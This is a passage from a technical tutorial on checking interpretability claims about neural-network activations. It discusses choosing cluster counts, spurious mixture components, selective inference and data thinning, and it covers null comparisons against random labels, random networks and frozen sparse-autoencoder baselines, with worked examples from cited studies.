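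| Method | New responses, range over 12 topics | Jiang and colleagues' responses |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture with BIC, 128 dimensions | 22–41 | 42 |
| Mixture with BIC, 256 dimensions | 20–52 | 44 |
| HDBSCAN | 6–17 | 5 |
| Spectral gap | 4–23 | 4 |

Every method selected more than two clusters at these settings, but the counts differed by up to a factor of ten on the same responses, so none of them is a good estimate of how many ideas the models have. The high BIC counts would be expected if the clusters don't have the assumed shape. They also depended on the amount of data, with BIC selecting 16 to 18 clusters on subsets of 750 of the shared responses and 42 on all 2,150. The subsets contained 15 models instead of 43, which may explain part of the difference.

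The other two methods sometimes found two clusters. HDBSCAN found two or three on the subsets of 750, and two on the full set when Schaeffer and colleagues required clusters to have at least 50 members. The spectral method found one to three on the subsets. A defender of the original claim could point to these results, although they come from smaller samples or deliberately coarse settings.

The better evidence against two clusters comes from labeling the responses directly, which doesn't require choosing $K$. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model read each response and record what the response compared time to. Of the shared responses, 90.2% compared time to a river, 4.5% to a thief and 3.3% to something to do with weaving. The responses are very concentrated, but "two clusters" is a poor description of them because they have one dominant idea and a long tail.

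All of these counts are for embeddings that a separate model computed from the models' outputs, not for the models' internal activations. A network could represent many candidate metaphors internally and still write about rivers nine times out of ten.

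## Find spurious components

Even with a reasonable number of components, some may not match a separate group in the data. For example, if a mixture model returns four kinds of refusal, one may be the tail of another. Spurious components can arise in several ways, and each tends to leave different signs in the fit.

### One lopsided group covered by several Gaussians

A second Gaussian can raise the likelihood just by covering the long tail of a lopsided group. This problem is well known in growth mixture models, which psychologists use to sort people by how a score changes over time. Bauer and Curran showed in 2003 that these models can find several groups in data from a single group that isn't Gaussian.

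In *Class enumeration false positive in skew-t family of continuous growth mixture models* (2020), Guerra-Peña, García-Batista and colleagues used Bauer and Curran's model to measure how often this happens. They simulated people from one group, with five measurements each, and fitted one class and then two. The skewed data had a skewness of 1.6 and an excess kurtosis of 4, both lower than those of an exponential distribution (2 and 6). The table shows how often each method wrongly preferred two classes in 500 simulated samples per condition. The bootstrap test is McLachlan's simulated likelihood-ratio test.

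| People per sample | Gaussian data: Gaussian classes, BIC | Skewed data: Gaussian classes, BIC | Skewed data: Gaussian classes, bootstrap test | Skewed data: skew-t classes, BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 35% | 32% | 2% | 0% |
| 200 | 9% | 15% | 4% | 0% |
| 800 | 3% | 41% | 41% | 0% |
| 3,200 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The skew-t distribution can be lopsided and heavy-tailed, so one class can cover the tail. Heavy tails alone weren't enough, since BIC chose two symmetric t-distributed classes in 99% of the largest skewed samples.

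Skew-t components are therefore a good check, but a researcher who selects models by BIC may not choose them. In Guerra-Peña and colleagues' largest skewed samples, a model with two symmetric t classes had the lowest average BIC, slightly below that of the correct model with one skew-t class. They simulated only one group, so their study can't show how often skew-t components miss real groups. *A Monte Carlo evaluation of growth mixture modeling* covers one to four groups in nearly two million simulations. The models often split a single non-Gaussian group, and with two real groups they did well only when one group changed steeply over time.

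Activations seem to have tails that could cause this problem. In GPT-2 and Pythia models, the entries of the activation vectors, pooled over all coordinates, usually fit a logistic distribution (excess kurtosis 1.2) better than a Gaussian. But pooling can produce heavy tails by itself. If every coordinate were Gaussian, half with a standard deviation of 1 and half with 3, the pooled values would have an excess kurtosis of 1.9. An auditor should therefore measure skewness and kurtosis within each fitted component, along its main directions of variation.

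When two components cover one heavy-tailed group, they usually have nearly the same centre, and one is narrow while the other is broad. If the group is lopsided, the broader component is centred to one side.

### A component that collapses onto a few points

A component with unrestricted variance can shrink onto a single activation and make the likelihood infinite. Each time its standard deviation halves, the log density at that point rises by 0.69 nats in one dimension, and by about 2,800 nats in 4,096 dimensions.

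In high dimensions, this can happen without an isolated point. Any 4,096 activations lie in a flat subspace of at most 4,095 dimensions, so a component fitted only to them has zero variance in some direction and infinite density. If the auditor sorts 5,000 requests into four groups with unrestricted covariances, at most one group can have enough members to avoid this.

Duplicate activations can also produce such components. Most language models read from left to right, so the activation at the first token doesn't depend on the rest of the text. If every text begins with the same marker, the activation at that marker is identical in every text. A component can shrink to fit only these copies and still account for a sizeable share of the data.

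The signs of a collapsed component are a tiny variance in at least one direction and a sudden jump in likelihood during fitting. Researchers can prevent it by removing duplicates and setting a minimum variance, or by making the components share a covariance or noise term, as Shafran and colleagues did.

### A fit that stops too early

Expectation-maximization never lowers the likelihood from one step to the next, so where it stops depends on where it starts. Suppose three equally large groups have standard deviation 1 and centres at 0, 10 and 100. If two of the three starting centres fall in the group at 100, the procedure can end with two components sharing that group and one broad component covering the other two groups. Small changes to the parameters no longer improve this fit, although its log-likelihood is about 0.62 nats per data point below that of the best fit.

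This error splits one real group between two components and merges two real groups into one component. The likely signs are two components that overlap almost completely and, elsewhere, a broad component whose data thin out in the middle. If refitting from a different starting point gives a higher likelihood, the first fit was not the best one.

### A continuum cut into pieces

Some models use a few groups to approximate a continuous distribution, much as a histogram approximates a curve. Sterba, Baldasaro and Bauer (2012) discuss this use in studies of how people change over time, and note that researchers often want to interpret the groups as literal subpopulations.

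Suppose refused requests vary evenly in severity from 0 to 1, and a mixture model divides this range into quarters. Requests at 0.24 and 0.26 then fall into different groups, while requests at 0.01 and 0.24 fall into the same one. Someone who reads only typical requests from each group might still think the four groups are distinct kinds of request.

Components fitted to a continuum usually form a chain, with each one overlapping its neighbours. Adding components makes each one cover a shorter stretch but doesn't reveal gaps between them. To look for a gap, an auditor can project new activations onto the line between two neighbouring centres and check whether the density dips. The activations must be new because, in thousands of dimensions, one can nearly always find a line along which the original activations look separated. A missing dip doesn't prove a continuum, since two real groups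 can overlap enough to hide it. The auditor can also read requests close to the boundary. If requests on opposite sides resemble each other more than they resemble the typical members of their own groups, the boundary is probably arbitrary.

### Components that follow tokens, positions or a few coordinates

A component can also match a real group in the activations, such as requests that end in a question mark, but be named after a concept that has little to do with that group. The distribution claim may then be true even though the naming claim is false.

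Script can have a similar effect. In GPT-2 and Pythia models, the distribution of an activation's values, ignoring which coordinate holds which value, is a very good indicator of Japanese text but only a weak indicator of topic. A mixture fitted to multilingual requests will probably separate scripts before it separates kinds of refusal.

A few very large coordinates can also dominate the grouping. If 4,095 coordinates have a standard deviation of 1 and the last has a standard deviation of 100, the last supplies 71% of the total variance. Methods based on Euclidean distance, such as k-means, will mostly split the data along it. The likelihood of a Gaussian mixture with unrestricted covariances doesn't favour large coordinates, but researchers often choose the mixture's starting centres with k-means, which does.

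To check for these effects, the auditor can tabulate the components against the last token, position, script and length of each request. If one of these attributes predicts the components well, she can hold it fixed and refit, for example on English requests that end in a full stop. Components that disappear reflected that attribute. She can also rescale every coordinate to the same variance and see whether the components change.

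### A procedure for checking each component

An auditor can combine these checks, starting with the cheapest:

1. List each component's size and its variance in every direction. In *Differential models of twin correlations in skew for body-mass index (BMI)*, the researchers rejected a third class because it contained no men in one sample and under 2% of the women in the other. But 2% of 5,000 refusals is 100 requests, which could be a rare but real kind. The auditor should read a small component's members before discarding it.
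2. Measure how much each pair of components overlaps. One way is to draw artificial points from the fitted mixture and count how often their posterior probabilities favour the wrong component. For two equally common bell curves with standard deviation 1, the error rate is 31% with centres one unit apart, 16% at two units and 2% at four. A high rate shows which pairs to examine, but doesn't show that they are one group.
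3. Refit from many random starts and compare the likelihoods, after excluding any fit with a collapsed component. If 5% of starts reach the best solution, 20 starts will all miss it 36% of the time, and 100 starts will all miss it 0.6% of the time.
4. Fit a simpler model without the groups, draw artificial datasets of the same size from it, and run the whole analysis on each. If tidy groups appear there just as often, then tidy groups in the real data are not evidence of separate kinds.
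5. Test the groups on data that played no part in forming them.

The simpler model in step 4 has to include any property of the data that could be mistaken for a group. For activations, a single skew-t group or a smooth curve with noise would be a better comparison than the single Gaussian class in Guerra-Peña and colleagues' bootstrap test. Simulating data with real groups but otherwise similar properties also helps the auditor check whether her method could tell real groups from spurious ones.

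### Why clusters differ on the data that formed them

Suppose we draw 100 points from one standard bell curve and split them at the median. The upper half averages about 0.8 and the lower half about −0.8. In an ordinary test for a difference between two groups of 50, this gap of 1.6 is eight standard errors, with a p-value around $10^{-15}$. But the test assumes the groups were chosen without looking at the values, and we used the values to choose them, so a large difference was inevitable.

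Gao, Bien and Witten (2020) show in *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering* that splitting the sample doesn't solve this. Suppose we find the boundary on one set of points and apply it to 100 new ones. The new points above the boundary still average about 0.8 and those below it about −0.8, because we used their values to assign them to groups. An auditor makes the same mistake if she assigns new requests to her four groups by their activations and then tests whether the groups' activations differ.

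Their correction compares the observed difference only with differences that would have led to the same clusters. Let $d$ be the distance between the two cluster centres and $\phi$ the distance that chance would produce if the true means were equal. Imagine pushing the two clusters together or pulling them apart along the line between their centres, and rerunning the clustering each time. If $S$ is the set of distances at which the algorithm still returns the same two clusters, the corrected p-value is

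$$p = P(\phi \ge d \mid \phi \in S).$$

In one of their examples, $d$ is 4 and $S$ contains every distance from 2.8 upwards. If each cluster has 18 points and each point has two measurements with standard deviation 3, the ordinary p-value is 0.0003 and the corrected one is 0.017. If $S$ started at 3.9 instead, the corrected p-value would be 0.67, because almost any data that produced these clusters would show a difference about this large.

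Gao and colleagues tested the correction on 600 immune cells, all of one type. Hierarchical clustering, which repeatedly merges the two most similar groups, divided the cells into three clusters. The ordinary p-values were below $10^{-307}$ for every pair of clusters, while the corrected ones were 0.20, 0.27 and 0.70. When they used 200 cells from each of three types instead, the clusters matched the types almost exactly and every corrected p-value was below $10^{-27}$.

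The correction can also miss real differences. In measurements of 107 penguins, the corrected test gave a p-value of 0.59 for two clusters from the same species, while the ordinary test gave 0.004. But the corrected test also gave 0.07, 0.29 and 0.71 for three pairs of clusters from different species, even though the clusters looked far apart in the plot.

The test assumes Gaussian noise with a known variance, which researchers normally have to estimate. Overestimating the variance is safe but makes real differences harder to detect. *Selective inference for k-means clustering* (2022) extends the approach to k-means. According to *Generalized Data Thinning Using Sufficient Statistics* (2023), researchers must fully specify the clustering procedure in advance, so an auditor who tried several layers and cluster counts before settling on four clusters can't use the standard test.

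A small corrected p-value also doesn't show that there are separate groups. The null hypothesis is that the clusters' true means are equal. If severity varies continuously, the mild half of the requests has a different true mean from the severe half, so the test should reject the null hypothesis.

### Splitting each activation in two

Another approach splits every data point instead of the sample. In data thinning, which Neufeld, Dharamshi and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Data thinning for convolution-closed distributions*, each observation becomes two independent parts that add up to the original. For a Gaussian observation $x$ with covariance $\Sigma$, one can draw noise $w$ with mean 0 and the same covariance and compute

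$$x^{(1)} = \frac{x + w}{2}, \qquad x^{(2)} = \frac{x - w}{2}.$$

The researcher clusters the first parts, gives each second part the label of its matching first part, and tests for differences between the clusters in the second parts. An ordinary test is valid because the second parts weren't used to assign the labels.

This works only if $w$ has the right covariance. Hivert, Agniel and colleagues (2024) point out in *Practical limitations for real-life application of data fission and data thinning* that when real groups exist, the right covariance is the one within each group, which a researcher can't compute without knowing the groups. Using the overall covariance instead makes the two parts dependent within each group. Suppose there are two equal-sized groups with variance 1 and centres at −3 and 3. The overall variance is 10, and noise with that variance gives the two parts a correlation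 of −0.82 within each group. If the clustering wrongly splits one group into a high half and a low half, the points in the high half will tend to have lower second parts than those in the low half. The test will then find a difference and appear to confirm the split.

Using the overall covariance also makes real groups harder to detect. In simulations by Hivert and colleagues, the test on the second parts lost much of its power even when clustering on the first parts was nearly perfect.

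*Negative binomial count splitting for single-cell RNA sequencing data* (2023) suggests clustering the two parts separately and comparing the results, but this also requires the parts to be independent. Encoding the data with a model before the test, as an SAE would, can also introduce dependence. *Reducing double-dipping in single-cell topic models with three-way count splitting* (2026) therefore divides gene counts into three parts, one for fitting the model, one for encoding each cell and one for testing. These methods rely on known distributions for counts, and activations have no comparable distribution.

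It is probably more practical for the auditor to test something the clustering never used. She could have people who don't know which group each reply is in record whether it offers a helpline, then test whether the rate differs between groups. An ordinary test is valid here, and a difference would show that the groups carry information about the replies, although a continuum cut into four groups could also produce one.

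### The search for belief triangles in Gemma

A recent study searched for a continuous structure with distinct corners and had to distinguish it from one of these artefacts. The idea comes from hidden Markov models, in which an unseen state changes over time and influences each token. An observer who sees only the tokens can assign a probability to each possible state. These probabilities add up to 1, so with three states the possible beliefs form a triangle, with certainty at the corners. For more states, the corresponding shape is called a simplex. Earlier work found such shapes in the activations of small transformers trained on sequences from hidden Markov models.

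Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for them in layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, a model trained on ordinary text. The search started from an SAE with 16,384 directions:

1. Sort the directions into 512 groups, and separately into 768, so that each group lies close to a low-dimensional subspace.
2. For each candidate group, compute what its directions contribute to the activation at every token where at least one of them is active.
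3. Fit a neural network that describes each contribution as a weighted average of a few extreme points, the corners. The weights are the position in the simplex.
4. Try two to seven corners and keep groups for which the reconstruction error stops falling sharply at three or more.

Levinson first tried the method on a small transformer trained on five independent hidden processes at once. The method recovered all five, and its groups accounted for between 31% and 89% of the variance in the true beliefs. These figures come from the best of many settings. The test shows that the method can find such structure when it exists, but doesn't measure how often the method finds structure that isn't there.

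In Gemma, the search produced 13 priority groups, 11 with three corners and two with four. For comparison, Levinson divided the directions at random into groups of the same sizes as the original ones, and three of these random groups passed the same screening. If real and random groups were equally likely to pass, a split at least as uneven as 13 to 3 in favour of the real groups would happen about 1% of the time. This is decent evidence that the sorting found related directions, as it was designed to do, but related directions don't necessarily encode beliefs.

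The main concern was what Levinson calls a tiling artifact. Several directions may each cover a different region of some shared variable, and a triangle can fit them even if the network represents no mixture of states. This resembles a continuum cut into pieces, except that the SAE does the cutting. Levinson argues that in this case the best single direction should predict the next token as well as the position in the triangle does. To test this, Levinson took the 50 tokens whose predicted probabilities varied most and compared how well the single direction and the position predicted each token's log-probability on data not used for fitting. Levinson ran the test separately on samples near the corners and samples from the interior.

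| Samples | Priority groups that passed | Null groups that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Near the corners | 3 of 13 | 0 of 3 |
| Interior | 4 of 13 | 0 of 3 |
| At least one of the two | 5 of 13 | 0 of 3 |

This contrast is weak because there were only three null groups. If real and random groups were equally likely to pass, all five passes would still fall among the priority groups 29% of the time. Two of the null groups were also larger than any priority group, with 51 and 47 directions compared with at most 26. The reported p-values, some below $10^{-15}$, are weaker evidence than they look. The test gives a p-value of about that size whenever all 50 comparisons go the same way, and it treats the 50 tokens as independent even though they come from the same samples.

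Another problem is that tiling can pass the test. Suppose a variable has three equally common regions, one direction is active in each, and a token's log-probability is −3, −2 and −1 in the three regions. The best single direction accounts for 75% of the variance, while the position in the triangle accounts for all of it, even though every sample sits at a corner and none is a mixture. Separate features that happen to occur together could have the same effect among interior samples. A stronger test would compare the triangle with a model that uses all the group's directions at once. Levinson acknowledges a similar possibility for the group with the most consistent result, whose 26 directions might combine several overlapping distinctions.

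The null groups were more informative in two other checks. Next-token predictions differed more between corners than within them for all 13 priority groups, but also for all three null groups. When Levinson pushed activations towards a corner and checked whether the generated text matched that corner's description, the null groups scored between 0.15 and 0.36, and seven of the eight eligible priority groups scored 0.36 or lower.

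The remaining group scored 0.42 and had also passed the prediction test near the corners. Levinson interprets its corners as third-person, first-person and second-person language. At each corner, a single direction supplies at least 97% of the group's activity. Existing automatic descriptions link the direction at the "third-person" corner to programming terms, and the one at the "first-person" corner to non-profit organisations and charitable donations. Those descriptions may be wrong, but we would also expect this pattern if the triangle joined three separate features.

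## Compare with random networks, random labels and random probes

In a null comparison, a researcher runs the same analysis on something known to lack the structure in question, as Levinson did with random groups in Gemma. If the results are similar, the original result is poor evidence for the structure. The researcher can randomise the labels, the network, the activations or part of the probe, and this choice determines which claim the comparison tests.

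| What to randomise | How to build the comparison | Claim it tests | What a similar result suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | Shuffle them, or give each word or position a fixed random label | Naming | The score needs no connection with the concept |
| All weights | Redraw every weight and keep the architecture and inputs | Training | Inputs and architecture are enough for the score |
| Some blocks | Redraw their weights and keep the rest | Training, for those blocks | Training those blocks adds nothing that the score measures |
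| Coordinates | Apply one random rotation to every activation | Distribution, for groups tied to single coordinates | No coordinate is special |
| Activations | Draw Gaussian points with the same mean and covariance | Distribution | Mean and covariance are enough for the score |
| Part of the probe | Freeze it at random values | Distribution | The score doesn't require learning that part |

### Random labels and selectivity

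The simplest comparison is to shuffle the labels across inputs, refit the probe and test it on new inputs. For example, an auditor using a latent subclass probe can shuffle the labels "refused" and "answered". If the refitted probe still finds a group she would call "self-harm", that group reflects differences among requests in general rather than anything specific to refusal. A mixture fitted only to refused requests has no labels to shuffle, but she can fit the same mixture to answered requests on the same topics and check whether the same groups appear.

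Shuffled labels are a weak baseline, because nothing about an input predicts its label. Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced a harder comparison in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. Their main task was to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 part-of-speech tags. For the control task, they drew one random tag for each distinct word and used it wherever the word occurred. A probe can predict these tags on new sentences, but only by memorising which word has which tag. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

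| Probe on the first layer of ELMo | Part-of-speech accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All three probes are about equally accurate on the real task, but the one with 1,000 units can memorise arbitrary tags almost as well as it predicts real ones. It may therefore have memorised the real tags too, though its accuracy doesn't prove that it did. Dropout, a popular way to restrain probes by randomly switching off units during training, barely changed this probe's selectivity (from 4.5 to 4.1).

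One objection to selectivity is that control accuracy depends on the activations as well as the probe. The same kind of linear probe had a control accuracy of 75.7% on an untrained network that received ELMo's word vectors, 71.2% on ELMo's first layer and 65.2% on its second. The probe's capacity was the same, so the difference must come from how easily it could identify words from the activations. A layer that represents both part of speech and word identity well will therefore have low selectivity, even if it represents part of speech as well as any other layer.

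Hewitt and Liang use this dependence to compare layers. Accuracy was 0.6 points lower on ELMo's second layer than on its first, but selectivity was 5.4 points higher, so they suggest that probes on the first layer may rely more on word identity. That is plausible, but the results could also arise because the second layer discards word identity. Selectivity is more useful for choosing between probes on the same activations than for ranking layers or networks.

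### Controls matched for position

A control task should give the probe access to whatever shortcut it might be using. For part of speech this is word identity, but in other tasks it may be length, topic or position in the text. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) had to account for position in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*. They took the intermediate steps that a language model writes before an answer and copied the activation at each token into a second run, in which the prompt told the model to answer immediately. If the second run gave the correct answer, they labelled the activation "recovering". They tested whether a linear probe could predict this label on questions it had not seen.

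Activations from early tokens recover the answer more often than those from late tokens, so the probe could do better than chance by estimating a token's position. Mehrafarin and Konstas trained two control probes. The first learned to predict a random label shared by all activations at the same position. The second was trained on the real labels, shuffled among activations at the same position to preserve each position's success rate. The table gives the average AUROC over 25 tasks.

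| Model | Real labels | One random label per position | Real labels shuffled within positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | .836 | .615 | .552 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | .796 | .599 | .532 |

The last column shows that position alone gives an AUROC of about .55, so it explains little of the real probe's score. All 50 probes (25 tasks on two models) scored higher than this control, although the margin was only .042 for Qwen on a task about causal judgement.

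Shuffling within positions also mixes the labels of different questions, so a probe could beat the control by detecting easy questions. Shuffling the labels among the tokens of each question instead would test for this, because it would preserve each question's success rate. An auditor can control for length in the same way, by shuffling group labels only among requests of similar length.

### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

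Random labels can show that a score depends on a real pattern in the activations, but not that the network learned the pattern. For that, a researcher has to randomise the network. Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia, a family of language models, at sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with four altered versions:

- The original weights from before any training.
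- Random weights with the same mean and variance as each trained weight matrix.
- The same kind of random weights, but with the trained token embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the input) and the trained output matrix.
- The trained weights, with a fresh random vector in place of every token embedding, so that the same token never had the same vector twice.

The fourth version removes all information about the text from the input, so explanations of its SAE directions should fail. This version serves as a check on the scoring method.

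To score an SAE, they picked 100 of its directions at random. For each one, a language model read texts on which the direction was active and wrote an explanation. The model was then given texts with some tokens marked, and used the explanation to judge whether the direction was active on those tokens.

In the largest model, the AUROC of these judgements was similar for the trained network and the three random ones, while the version with random inputs scored near chance. The trained and random networks were also closer to each other in how well the SAEs reconstructed their activations than either was to the version with random inputs. The gap in explanation scores between trained and random networks was wider in small models, and earlier work on one-layer transformers had found that such scores separated the two well. An auditor therefore can't assume that a comparison from one model size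 holds at another.

Random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones gave results closer to the trained network's than its initial weights did, especially in large models. Training changes the scale of the weights, and this alone may affect a score. If the auditor compares her network only with its state before training, she could mistake an effect of scale for a learned concept.

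One measure did separate trained from random networks. Heap and colleagues computed the entropy of each direction's activity across different tokens, which is low when the direction is active on only a few. In trained networks the entropy rose through the layers, whereas in random networks it tended to stay lower, because most directions followed one or a few tokens. High entropy isn't enough to show that a direction represents an abstract concept, because entropy was also high when the inputs were random. Heap and colleagues treat the measure as a proof of concept, and they don't claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained networks than in random ones.

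### How random networks preserve structure

A defender of the SAE results could reply that the directions in random networks are real. A random network still computes a function of its input, and an SAE may describe that function accurately. Heap and colleagues make this point themselves and use a simple model to show how it could happen. Suppose an input vector is a sum of a few features, $x = Dz$, where the columns of $D$ are feature directions and most entries of $z$ are zero. A random layer with weight matrix $W$ turns this into

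$$Wx = (WD)\,z.$$

The features have new directions, but the same few are active on each input. If one feature represented the word "kitchen", an SAE could still find a direction that is active on that word, and a reader would explain it correctly.

Real layers are also partly nonlinear, so Heap and colleagues passed artificial data through a small random network with a nonlinear step. SAEs could still describe the outputs sparsely, but the descriptions were almost as sparse when the inputs were Gaussian noise with no features. Random networks may therefore create sparse structure as well as preserve it, and Heap and colleagues do not settle which effect explains their main results.

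How much a random network preserves also depends on the data. Heap and colleagues cite a study of chess in which SAEs found considerably more meaningful structure in a trained transformer than in a random one. They suggest that many concepts in language are rare and closely tied to particular words, while useful chess concepts, such as the knight fork, need not be rare. Refused requests are probably closer to the language case, because their vocabulary differs from that of other requests.

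### A significance test against random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns this comparison into a statistical test. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found "brain activity" that predicted the emotions in the photographs, because the researchers had deliberately made thousands of comparisons without correcting for their number. The 2025 paper reports a similar result for a BERT language model with random weights, in which both a search for correlations and a probe appeared to detect the sentiment of film reviews.

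The test needs a score $T$, such as probe accuracy. The researcher computes $T_{\text{obs}}$ for the trained network, redraws the weights $B$ times, and repeats the whole analysis on each random network to get $T^{(1)}, \dots, T^{(B)}$. The p-value is

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T^{(b)} \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B + 1}.$$

The added 1 counts the trained network as one of the draws. If training made no difference to the score, the trained network would be equally likely to take any rank among the $B+1$ networks. The smallest possible p-value is therefore $1/(B+1)$, or 0.048 with 20 random networks and 0.0099 with 100.

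Suppose the auditor asks people to sort her 5,000 refused requests by the reason for refusal, without showing them her four components. The adjusted Rand index between their categories and her components is 0.42. She then randomly redraws the network's weights 20 times, runs the same requests through each new network and fits four components to each set of activations. If two of the random networks reach 0.42, the p-value is 3/21, or 0.14, and she has little evidence that training produced the agreement. If none does, the p-value is 1/21, or 0.048.

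If she had tried 12 layers and reported the best, this p-value would be too low. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, so she would need a p-value of at most 0.0042, which takes at least 239 random networks. She could use fewer random networks by searching all 12 layers in each of them too and comparing the best results. Then 20 would be enough again.

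*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the test to three probing tasks, with 100 random networks each. The first task was to predict the sentiment of film reviews from BERT's activations, averaged over each text. Probes on every trained layer did far better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random networks. A random network can still preserve information about which words a review contains. If it gives every word its own random vector and averages these over a review, the vectors barely overlap, since two random vectors in BERT's 768 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.04 in magnitude. The dot product of this average with the vector for "excellent" therefore roughly measures how often that word occurs, and a linear probe can use such word counts to predict sentiment.

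BERT may still have learned something about sentiment. Its advantage over the random networks grew in the later layers, and a test on 1,000 sentences can miss a small advantage.

On the second task, predicting part of speech, only BERT's middle layers did significantly better than the random networks. Much of this information is already in the token embeddings and remains after passing through random layers. The researchers therefore recommend reporting how much the trained network adds to the random baseline. This recommendation fits Hewitt and Liang's finding that a linear probe reached 96.3% accuracy on their untrained network, against 97.2% on ELMo's first layer.

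The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using Pythia-160m. The researchers kept the trained embeddings and randomised only the transformer blocks. A linear probe explained about 45% of the variance in location from the embeddings, and about 38% after the random blocks. The trained network's final layers beat the 38% by about 25 standard deviations. The researchers conclude that the model learns to represent space beyond what is in the embeddings. To support that conclusion, the trained layers have to beat the embeddings' 45%, because a network that passed the embeddings on unchanged would also beat 38%. Since the embeddings are also trained, this comparison can only test what the blocks contribute.

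The auditor can randomise blocks in the same way to find out where her groups come from. If the groups still appear at layer 12 after she redraws the weights of blocks 7 to 12, those blocks' trained weights aren't needed to produce them there. If the groups disappear, the cause is less clear, because the random blocks may have scrambled information that earlier blocks supplied. If the developer has kept partly trained versions of the network, the auditor can use them to find out when the groups appeared during training.

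### Rotated activations and matched Gaussian data

A random rotation $R$ of the activations is cheap, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* includes it among its recommended comparisons. But it can't test an ordinary linear probe. If every activation $h$ becomes $Rh$, replacing the probe's weights $w$ with $Rw$ gives

$$(Rw)^\top (Rh) = w^\top h,$$

because rotations preserve angles and lengths. Every prediction stays the same, so an equally good score after rotation tells the auditor nothing. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) show that the same holds for any invertible linear change of coordinates, with or without a shift. K-means and Gaussian mixtures with unrestricted covariances are also unaffected by rotation. The mixture of factor analyzers is different, because it assumes that the noise is independent across coordinates.

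Rotation is a good test of claims about single coordinates. If the auditor reports that coordinate 1,733 tracks refusal, she can search the coordinates of many rotated copies for one that tracks refusal equally well. If she usually finds one, coordinate 1,733 isn't special.

The matched Gaussian comparison is a simple version of the simulation check for spurious components. The auditor draws points from a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance as her activations and fits four components to them. She then compares how much the components improve the likelihood of new points in the real and simulated data. A larger improvement on the real data shows only that the activations aren't a single Gaussian, so one lopsided group could pass the test.

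### Sparse autoencoders with frozen random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomised parts of the SAE, whereas the probe was free to learn in the earlier comparisons. They built three baselines. The first freezes the decoder, so the dictionary directions stay random. The second lets each direction move but keeps its cosine similarity with its random starting direction at 0.8 or above. The third freezes the encoder's weights, which largely determine when each direction is active. In each baseline, the rest of the SAE trains as usual.

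They compared these baselines with fully trained SAEs on several measures. Interpretability measures how accurately a language model can use a written description of a direction to predict whether it is active on a text. Sparse probing measures how well the single most relevant direction predicts a concept such as sentiment. For causal editing, they changed SAE coefficients to alter one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without altering others, such as the language people speak there.

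None of the three baselines does well on every test, and the headline figures come from different baselines. Those figures are close to the ones for trained SAEs, at .87 against .90 on interpretability, .69 against .72 on sparse probing, and .73 against .72 on causal editing. The table covers one SAE design on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B.

| SAE | Variance explained | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
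|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | .85 | .72 | .72 |
| Directions stay near their random start | .79 | .66 | .73 |
| Directions fully frozen | .57 | .69 | .55 |
| Encoder fully frozen | .48 | .64 | .64 |

The baseline that matches trained SAEs on editing is also the least random of the baselines. A direction can keep a cosine of 0.8 with its random start and still have a cosine of 0.6 with a feature perpendicular to that start, since $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given feature has practically no chance of lying within the permitted distance of a random start. A near-perfect match is therefore very unlikely, but training can still align a direction substantially with the feature. When they raised the minimum cosine to 0.95, which leaves much less room for this, the editing score fell only to .68, so the objection only partly undermines their point.

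The interpretability figures have a similar weakness. Each direction's description is based on the texts where it is active, and in both decoder baselines a trained encoder determines which texts those are. The frozen encoder is the stricter test, and only about 30% of directions scored above .7 with it.

Korznikov and colleagues compared trained and frozen SAEs 30 times on each measure, across three layers from two language models. The trained SAEs were significantly better on variance explained in all 30 comparisons, on sparse probing in 21 and on causal editing in 20. With three training runs per SAE, there could be real differences in the other comparisons that were too small to detect.

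Some of the editing results are close because neither the trained nor the frozen SAEs achieved much. The editing score averages whether the intended fact changed and whether the other facts stayed the same, so an edit that changes nothing should score about .5. On the other two layers they tested, trained SAEs scored between .51 and .53 and frozen ones between .48 and .52. One frozen SAE that explained none of the variance scored .485. Scores this close to .5 can't show that random directions are as good as learned ones.

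Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticising the evaluation methods, not SAEs in general, and the sparse probing result supports this well. Among 73,728 random directions, for almost any concept, some will correlate with it, so finding one that predicts sentiment is weak evidence that the SAE learned a sentiment feature. The auditor can run a similar check on her mixture. She picks four requests at random, assigns every other request to whichever of the four has the nearest activation, and asks people to name the resulting groups. If they find the random groups as easy to name as her original ones, the ease of naming isn't evidence for her four components.

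### Planting a known structure

Null comparisons can't show whether a method finds structure that is there. To test this, a researcher can plant known structure and try to recover it, as Levinson did with a small transformer. Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 random feature directions, with about 20 active in each sample. They then trained four kinds of SAE with the correct number of directions and level of sparsity.

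When all features were equally common, three of the four designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. In one of them, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a cosine above 0.8 with any of the design's directions. The fourth design, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of coefficients for each input, recovered 99.9% of the features, so the task was possible.

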